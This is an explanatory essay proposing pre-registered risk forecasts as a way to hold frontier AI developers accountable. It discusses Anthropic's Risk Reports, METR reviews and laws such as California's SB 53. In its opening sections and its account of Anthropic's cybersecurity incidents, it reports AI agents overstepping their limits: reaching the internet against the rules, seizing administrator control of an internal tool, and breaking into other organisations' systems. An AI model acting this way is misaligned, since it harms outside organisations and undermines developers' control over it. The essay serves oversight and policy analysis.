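# Pre-registered risk forecasts as a way to hold frontier AI developers to account

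## What a pre-registered risk forecast is and the dispute it is meant to settle

A pre-registered risk forecast is a dated, unalterable record in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) states, before putting a model to use, how likely it thinks a particular failure is. It is still a proposal, aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its supporters borrow the idea from medicine, where researchers register a trial before they run it. They want these forecasts to settle a dispute that tends to follow an accident. The company says nobody could have foreseen the harm, its critics say the harm was obvious all along, and neither side has anything written beforehand that would show who is right.

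A case from 2026 comes close to this pattern. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (programs that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) gives the state's view as "entirely foreseeable". *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) had already described the agents' actions as "not unforeseeable 'escapes'", based on what happened at OpenAI before the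 break-in. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could go on. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal tool. OpenAI put partial fixes in place and resumed the work on 7 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

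OpenAI has not answered in the same terms. Its spokesman told reporters that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company conceded in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* mentions "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated" in a general remark about capable systems, but does not claim that the incident was one of them. Nguyen and colleagues still expect to hear that defence, and they warn investigators that asking first why a model misbehaved lets a company present the incident as novel.

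None of this material contains a probability that OpenAI wrote down before the test began. The warnings of May and June show what staff saw once the agents were running, not what the company believed about the odds when it decided to run them. The spokesman's remark is also unclear about timing. It helps California if every laboratory had identified the problem before July but helps OpenAI if they identified it afterwards, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack. How obvious the danger looks now is weak evidence of how predictable it was, since people tend to judge an event as more predictable once they know that it happened (hindsight bias).

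### The four parts of a forecast

The device has four parts: a named failure, a probability, a period, and a record that nobody can alter. An invented entry might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 August 2027, an AI agent that we operate, in testing or in public service, will gain unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system. Probability: 6%. Filed 20 February 2027.

Each part of the forecast makes it harder for the company to reinterpret it later. If the company had written "serious misuse" instead of describing the event, it could argue afterwards that the accident did not qualify. It could also defend the word "low" after almost any outcome, which is why it gives a figure of 6%. The period matters because small risks add up. If the chance of failure is 1% on each of a hundred independent occasions, the chance of getting through all of them safely is only 37%.

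To create a fixed record, a developer can file its forecast with an outside archive that stamps the date, or it can keep the text sealed and publish a hash, a short string computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. But a developer could seal many contradictory forecasts and open only the one that proved accurate, so the archive has to list every entry, opened or not.

The phrase "in testing or in public service" is included because the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A forecast tied to public release would have missed that intrusion, so "before deployment" also has to mean before the developer's own staff start using the model.

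### Where pre-registration comes from

Medical researchers established the practice of pre-registration. The United States opened its public registry of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish trials that were still unregistered when the first patient enrolled. A registry entry specifies the treatment, the type of patient and the main outcome the researchers will measure.

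Fixing the main outcome early prevents researchers from choosing one that shows an effect only by luck. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure twenty independent outcomes, each with the usual 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. The chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can report a success for a useless drug more often than not. Registration also lets others see when a company runs a trial and never publishes the result. Psychologists began registering their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data in the 2010s, after teams failed to repeat a number of well-known findings. Some journals now accept a paper based on the plan alone.

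The rule that nobody may change the question after seeing the answer carries over to AI risk. A developer cannot narrow its definition of failure after an accident, and critics cannot pick the one warning out of hundreds that came true and present it as what everybody knew. All entries also stay on file, including the embarrassing ones.

The analogy has limits, though. A trial produces its result on a schedule, and the researchers are trying to bring that result about, whereas a developer is trying to prevent the event it forecasts, and its precautions change the odds. A bigger difficulty is that a single observation can count against a hypothesis but can hardly ever refute a probability, since events with a true chance of 2% happen one time in fifty. After one accident, people can check what the developer had said it believed, but they need many forecasts to judge whether its estimates are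 any good.

### Thresholds, safety cases and extinction estimates

Frontier developers already have several ways of talking about danger, and it is easy to take one of them for a forecast.

Capability thresholds are the most familiar approach. A developer lists dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and commits to adding safeguards once a model has them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes these lists as the core of the safety frameworks that companies publish, which are organisation-wide policies that cover every frontier model a company builds. A threshold doesn't include an estimate of how likely harm is above or below it, so a developer can keep to its thresholds and still leave no record of whether it expected an accident that later happened. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*,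 by the economist Jason Abaluck (2026), adds that a threshold may be triggered too late, after a dangerous change in an ability that nobody was measuring.

Safety cases are more similar to pre-registered forecasts. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that following design rules did not make companies think hard about whether their systems were safe. A safety case can include a numerical limit on risk. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million. Experience could hardly test that claim, because even at exactly that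 rate a system would run for ten million years, on average, before the event occurred. Reviewers judge a safety case by the quality of its argument. A forecast need not include an argument or claim that the risk is acceptable, because outsiders can grade it against what happens. A developer's forecasting record could also serve as evidence for the probabilities in its safety cases.

Prominent people also give figures for the chance that AI ends humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gives more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. These are personal opinions about a whole technology. Most have no date, and Amodei's doesn't define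 the event, so people could later disagree about whether he was right. Hubinger's has both, but nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened. Axios notes that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while the public hears a safety alarm. It would be far easier to hold a company to a forecast that its agents will break into somebody else's computers by August.

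### What investigators could learn from a record

After an accident, such a record would help establish whether the developer had listed the failure, how likely it had thought the failure was, and whether its precautions matched that estimate.

If a failure is missing from a developer's list, that gives some support to the developer's claim that it did not foresee the failure. The support is weak if competitors with similar models had listed the same failure, and weaker still if the developer had reason to keep its list short.

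Investigators can learn more from the probability. If OpenAI had filed the invented entry above in early 2026, with the dates moved back a year and a probability of 30%, nobody could have called the event unforeseeable. NPR reports that, according to California, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of those episodes were necessarily break-ins, but if OpenAI had instead filed a probability of 0.1%, it would have had to explain how it arrived at such a low figure given that history.

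In practice, the number would matter most for judging the developer's precautions. If the company had put the chance of a break-in at 30%, its decision to continue the test after the alert of 27 June would look hard to defend. If it had put the chance at 0.1%, the same decision might be an honest mistake, and attention would shift to the estimate itself. Investigators would need to know what safeguards the developer had planned to make this comparison, so the developer would have to file them with the number. The entry would then be a conditional forecast, which is a probability that holds only if stated conditions are met, such as a block on internet access. Whether a court would reason the same way is a question of negligence law. The corresponding legal idea is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

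### How the proposal developed

The demand that laboratories state their own risk estimates first circulated on internet forums about AI safety, starting around 2023. One contributor sketched a page on which a laboratory would give its probability that an AI it had built would kill more than a billion people within five years, with separate figures for an AI takeover and for terrorism. The sketch specified a failure, a probability and a time period, and lacked only a fixed record to be a pre-registered forecast. Some people soon objected that a laboratory publishing such a figure alone might lose customers to a competitor that dismissed the subject as fearmongering, and that regulators might go after the candid company first. Others doubted this, because chief executives had already given alarming figures in interviews without visible damage to their businesses.

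A more official version appeared in January 2025. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training", and *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) set out what that promise could mean. Before a training run, companies would announce the level of capability they expected, the risks they saw, whether the model would approach a risk threshold, and which teams would test it. Outsiders could check at release whether the company had done what it said. They could also compare the expected capability with the planned computing power and data, and ask questions if these were out of proportion. Belfield asked for predicted levels of capability and risk, but not for probabilities.

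In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control over a superintelligence, a system better than humans at every intellectual task. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in building powerful AI. His own calculation had given a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat to human existence. He and three of his students had named the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, the physicist who is supposed to have approved the first nuclear test in 1945 only after estimating the odds that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), studies how weaker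 AI systems can supervise stronger ones. It proposes that the success rate of such supervision, measured under more realistic test conditions, could be used to estimate the constant.

The precedent is poorly documented. The Guardian gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, from an interview he gave in 1959, fourteen years after the test. The paper gives it as less than three in 100,000, which is ninety times as high, and calls the story apocryphal. There is no dated entry from 1945 to show which figure is right, or whether Compton relied on one at all.

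Tegmark's constant is also a single figure, with no time period, for a machine that did not exist when he proposed it. Abaluck's June 2026 proposal is closer to a pre-registered risk forecast. Under it, AI evaluators with inside access would forecast defined disasters over periods of one to twelve months, and regulators could act on the results.

Supporters of recorded forecasts argue that they would document what a developer believed before it had a reason to misremember, make its staff think through specific failures, and create a track record that helps outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. Belfield adds that the pre-training disclosures he proposes would take little extra work, because companies that keep their existing promises must already have most of the information. Opponents doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on an event that has never happened. They add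 that a written probability could become the strongest evidence against a company in a lawsuit, so its lawyers have good reason to advise against writing one, and that a company required to publish will choose vague events or convenient figures. Some details could also help attackers or competitors, so Belfield would give the full version only to governments. And a developer that publishes honestly while its competitors stay silent may look like the most dangerous company in the industry.

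## What frontier developers publish about risk today

Of the documents frontier developers publish, Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a recorded forecast. These are periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from the company's models. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. Both rate risks in words rather than numbers, and Anthropic revised several of the ratings in the second, so comparing the two shows how far outsiders can hold a developer to such ratings.

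### What Anthropic has promised to publish

Anthropic committed to publishing the reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it must publish a report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus any internal model that it judges significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the "remaining absolute risk", meaning the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. It must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk.

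The policy does not require Anthropic to state probabilities or to set resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. In the compulsory review of past reports, Anthropic must disclose where its safeguards departed from what it had described, explain decisions to use risky models internally between reports, and acknowledge which safety goals it missed. It does not have to assess whether its earlier risk ratings were right.

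Anthropic has to arrange an external review of a risk report only in some cases. It must do so if the report covers a model that it judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and it has cut so much from the public version that outsiders can't properly assess the conclusions. It must also do so if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. The Trust, which is independent of Anthropic's shareholders and appoints some of the company's directors, had not asked by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

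### The February ratings

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) covered four threats and focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

| Threat | What could happen | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
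| Automated research and development | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or models with dangerous goals exploit the new technology | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to such weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

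Anthropic writes on its policy page (2026) that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February summary gives no probabilities and no period for any of the ratings. In a footnote on sabotage, Anthropic says it is concerned with actions that cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. Without a baseline, that could be a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%, and the reader doesn't know how likely Anthropic thinks such an increase is.

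### The numbers in the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains some probabilities, but none is attached to a rating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists those from its discussion of novel weapons in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three high figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500 for each group. The three low figures give one in 200,000. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches these results if there are ten such groups.

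This estimate is much closer to a forecast than the labels in the table, since it covers a set period and shows its steps. It is still hard to use as a forecast because the top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and it covers a catastrophe anywhere in the world without isolating the contribution of Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz also suggests that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides, and he finds the figure for use "crazy low".

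Anthropic gives no figure for the risk from automated research because, it writes, the probabilities are difficult to assess and "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". That is a fair reason not to publish one company-wide number, but a range of staff estimates would have been more informative than the word "low".

The section on misalignment (a model's tendency to act in ways its developers would object to) breaks the risk down by type of misalignment. For each type, Anthropic treats the risk as the product of three terms: the probability that the problem exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But it gives all the terms in words rather than numbers, so nobody can multiply them. For example, it describes severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and has gone undetected as "very unlikely", and catastrophic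 harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Verbal ratings are also hard to add up. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where someone secretly trains a model to misbehave, as "low". It also writes that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for misalignment risk. Mowshowitz objects that the first rating rules out the second, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic might reply that "very low" referred only to misalignment that arises by accident. Readers can't tell whether there is a mistake because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions. If Anthropic gave figures instead, readers could check by adding them.

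Anthropic has mixed up the labels "low" and "very low" before. In the system card (the technical document released with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the executive summary described the alignment risk as "low", but a later section described it as "very low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low".

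### What changed between February and August

The rise in the misalignment rating, from "very low" to "low", drew most of the press coverage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the rise to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty but still thought its arguments probably supported the old one. Anthropic's senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a review of the draft that the company requested from a Claude model and published. The model, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

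*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. The fourth, which it found in August, had happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", it therefore didn't know that an early version had already broken into a real system.

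This is weak evidence that the February rating was wrong. The rating was about actions that make a global catastrophe more likely, and a break-in during a badly configured test falls well short of that. It is better evidence that Anthropic's monitoring had missed something the company would have wanted to know. If in February the company had forecast break-ins as a precursor event (a less severe and more frequent event that tends to come before a catastrophe), outsiders could have scored the forecast, but no break-in would have counted against it until somebody noticed the break-in.

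The chemical and biological rating is a better test because Anthropic found a specific mistake in that area. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs meant to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so staff could find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors did not screen them well enough to stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about.

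Anthropic then used a Claude model to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people try to get past the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it published at the time.

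The February rating therefore rested on a false picture of the safeguards. Anthropic's February summary listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections, but Anthropic had not vetted these contractors itself. This doesn't contradict the rating, since no attack took place, and that is the outcome nearly every time whether the risk is "very low" or "low".

Readers also can't tell how much Anthropic changed its estimate. If "very low" meant 0.01% and "low" meant 1%, the discovery raised the estimate a hundredfold. If the words meant 0.9% and 1.1%, the estimate hardly changed. Publishing a number each time would have shown the size of the change, though no number published in February would have revealed that the classifiers were off.

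Anthropic's published verbal rating was still useful because it let outsiders see that the company had changed its assessment, in which direction, and why. A company with no published rating could have corrected the setting in April and said nothing. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### METR's verdicts on the ratings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these assessments. In March 2026 it agreed, with reservations, that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support the conclusion. The risk could still have been very low even if the argument was inadequate. Lack of access is unlikely to explain METR's verdict. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated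 R&D" section* records that the reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR (2026) published two versions of that review. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Correcting a report is sensible if the original stays on file, as it would under pre-registration.

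METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models covered were low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. Anthropic held that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The disagreement matters because crossing the threshold can make external review compulsory, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it.

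Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. The new wording makes clear that a steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In May it had rewritten the threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepts its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new test. The new definitions may well be better. But if Anthropic had filed a forecast in February that its models would cross neither threshold by August, whether the forecast was correct could have depended on which wording it used. Pre-registration would have held Anthropic to the old wording.

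The independence of these reviews has varied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. The reviewers said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any of their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers if Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material.

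### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the scoring of frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their frameworks around capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open entirely new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case for it.

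OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more precise than anything in Anthropic's February table and would work quite well as the event in a forecast. But neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind commits to stating how likely that event is. Both companies also report mainly when they release a model, so unlike Anthropic, they don't give outsiders a regular series of company-wide ratings to compare over time.

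*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would have reached only 52%. Almost all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, which is a stated limit on how probable a given harm may be before the company refuses to go ahead. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026 after the scoring, doesn't set a numerical limit either. The lack of tolerances is closely connected to the lack of forecasts, because a company with such a limit would need an estimate of its actual risk to compare with it.

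### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws that followed in California, New York and the European Union. The laws mostly call for the same kinds of document as the frameworks, which is one reason they do little to get numbers published.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model when they release it. For models they use internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, they must send regular risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require developers to include probabilities in any of these documents.

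The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system evading its developer's control. This defines the harm precisely enough to forecast. But because the risk must be "foreseeable", a developer has to decide what it could foresee before it knows what it must assess, and it need not explain in the public summary how it decided. California's case against OpenAI also involves the word "foreseeable", in a different legal setting.

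SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A risk rating given in words is hard to prove false. If a developer published a numerical estimate, an investigator could at least compare it with the estimates the company used internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows the Californian model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Such auditors could check that a developer filed its forecast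 on time and that nobody has altered it since.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring forecasts. Developers can sign the Code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each "systemic risk", the Act's term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The estimates can be in numbers or words, so a label such as "moderate" is enough.

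The Code has stricter requirements on timing. Signatories define tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and must estimate when they expect to develop a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. This forecast can be checked later, but it predicts a capability, so a developer could get the date right without having said how likely it thought an accident was. The estimate goes to the EU's AI Office as part of the developer's framework, and the public may see only a summary of that framework.

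Outsiders also need to know when harm happens in order to score a forecast of it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that this duty depends heavily on how one defines a serious incident. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

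## Writing and scoring a forecast that can be checked

Nobody can score a risk rating such as "very low" as right or wrong. To make a forecast that can be scored, a developer has to settle in advance what people would otherwise argue about after an accident. Abaluck offers a template with five fields and asks for as much detail as in the contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where bettors can lose money by misreading the wording.

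The table below puts his example next to an invented rewrite of a real rating. The real rating is from February 2026, when Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

| Field | Abaluck's example | Anthropic's rating, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI gives general access to a future model, GPT-7, before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 4.6 on public sale and intends its classifiers to cover everyone except a listed set of exempt users |
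| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An attack with a known chemical or biological agent kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | The attack happens between 1 March 2026 and 28 February 2027 |
| Geographic scope | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 did a lot to bring it about | The attackers got help from Claude Opus 4.6 and would probably have failed without help from AI |

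To finish the entry on the right, Anthropic would add a filing date and a probability, such as 0.05%. That figure is invented too.

### What each field settles

Anthropic writes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any law's definition. If an attack killed 200 people, the company could say that it had been rating the risk of something far worse. The rewritten entry rules out that argument by using the threshold in California's SB 53. A single threshold can still mislead. Under Abaluck's threshold of one million deaths, an attack that killed 900,000 people would be recorded as no event, so it would be sensible to file forecasts for the same event at several levels of severity.

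Organisations can also redefine failure little by little. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how NASA did this before it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Aviation regulators treat a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept turning up in the Shuttle's engines, NASA began to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that the cracks might be just a maintenance problem, but NASA had changed the test after seeing the results, which a fixed outcome field prevents.

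A fixed outcome would also have narrowed a disagreement between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate the work fully. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it, and that this could also be dangerous. If Anthropic had named an event, such as its research running at twice the earlier pace for three months, both organisations would have been estimating the probability of the same event.

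Abaluck's example uses a fixed deadline, so the period the forecast covers depends on when OpenAI releases GPT-7. It would cover eighteen months of use if the release came on 1 December 2027, but only twelve if it came on 31 May 2028. A fixed period that starts on the day of release avoids this. The entry should also set a later date for the ruling, perhaps a year after the deadline, because a break-in can go unnoticed for months and investigators may need months to trace where the attacker got help. The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 went unnoticed until August.

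The scope field prevents a developer from excluding an attack because it happened abroad. It could also specify the attackers, but the rewritten entry deliberately does not. Anthropic's February ratings covered poorly resourced attackers with known weapons and better-resourced attackers with novel ones, but not better-resourced attackers with known weapons.

The causal field is the hardest to write. Anthropic said its rating held both for the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models and for the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These two risks can be very different. Suppose five companies sell equally helpful models and an attacker uses Claude. Anthropic could say the attacker would otherwise have used a competitor's model, so Claude was not a but-for cause (one without which the harm would not have happened). Any of the other four could make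 the same excuse if its model had been used. The test in the rewritten entry is therefore whether the attack would have failed without help from *any* AI. Abaluck's "but-for or substantial contributing factor" is looser, and people could argue for years about what counts as substantial.

Abaluck's template has no field for naming who will decide such questions. A developer could name a judge when it files its forecast, for example a panel of three outside experts. If it chose the panel after an accident, it could pick sympathetic members.

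### Why forecasts need conditions

A developer's precautions can make a sound forecast look wrong. Suppose its staff forecast a 20% chance that AI agents will break into an outside system during a test. Managers read the forecast and cut the internet connection, and no break-in occurs. If the forecast stated no conditions, critics might call it a false alarm, and the staff might withhold their next warning. The staff can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on the agents having internet access, so that it is void if the connection is cut. They should also file a forecast for the test without internet access, say 1%, which would then be the one scored.

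High figures are the most likely to become void because they are the most likely to prompt a precaution. After a few years, a careful developer's scored record would consist mainly of low figures for well-protected systems, and outsiders would have little evidence of whether its high figures had been right. They would have much better evidence about the high figures of a developer that ignored its own warnings.

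A conditional forecast also doesn't show what a safeguard achieves. A company might skip its biosecurity safeguards only for models that know little biology. Its unprotected models would then be its safest, and it might honestly forecast less risk for them than for its protected models, even though the safeguards work. Abaluck accepts that regulators would rather know how much intervening would change the risk, but he thinks such estimates would depend too heavily on the details of the intervention. He also thinks a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed, even if it doesn't show which one.

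The developer must also choose its conditions carefully. In February, Anthropic described several groups of users whose conversations its classifiers did not block, including up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. It did not mention the roughly 50,000 contractors who also had unblocked access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If the forecast had been conditional on the classifiers *running* for everyone else, the condition would have been false on the day of filing, and Anthropic's own mistake would have voided the forecast. The rewritten entry therefore refers to what Anthropic *intends*. The developer should include the chance that a safeguard is switched off without anyone noticing in its estimate, because that chance is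 part of the risk.

### The catch-all entry

A developer will miss some possible failures, however long its list. In the February report, Anthropic listed eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon from its better-protected models. It redacted one and did not mention contractors in the other seven. By August, it thought that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the companies that supplied its contractors.

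The last item on Anthropic's list covered any other case in which an attacker gets significant help "despite not doing any of the above". Anthropic gave no probability for this, but called it unlikely because of how it had designed its classifiers, the same classifiers that were not running for the contractors.

A catch-all entry would turn this remainder into a forecast by stating the chance that one of the developer's models contributes to an incident of a given severity in a way that no other entry covers. If the named failures add up to 1% and the catch-all is 0.1%, the developer is claiming to have thought of about nine-tenths of the danger. A catch-all of 3% would be an admission that most of the danger comes from failures it hasn't thought of. If an unlisted accident then happened, the developer could still say it hadn't foreseen that particular failure, but it could hardly claim to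 have believed its list was complete.

Feynman made an early estimate of this kind for the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. Since the engineers were evidently fixing the faults, he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds was 500 missions, and he put the chance of a surprise at 1 in 500 per engine per mission without needing to know what it would be. NASA's managers put the risk of engine failure from all causes at 1 in 100,000, which is 200 times lower than his estimate for unforeseen faults alone.

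An AI developer could make a similar estimate by counting how many of its past incidents had been on its list beforehand. It could also abuse the catch-all by naming only two or three failures and using the catch-all for everything else. This would be a hedged forecast, one so broad that almost no outcome could count against it. To discourage this, the rules could require the developer to report after each period which incidents fell into the catch-all, and to give each its own entry in the next filing.

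### Fixing the record without helping attackers

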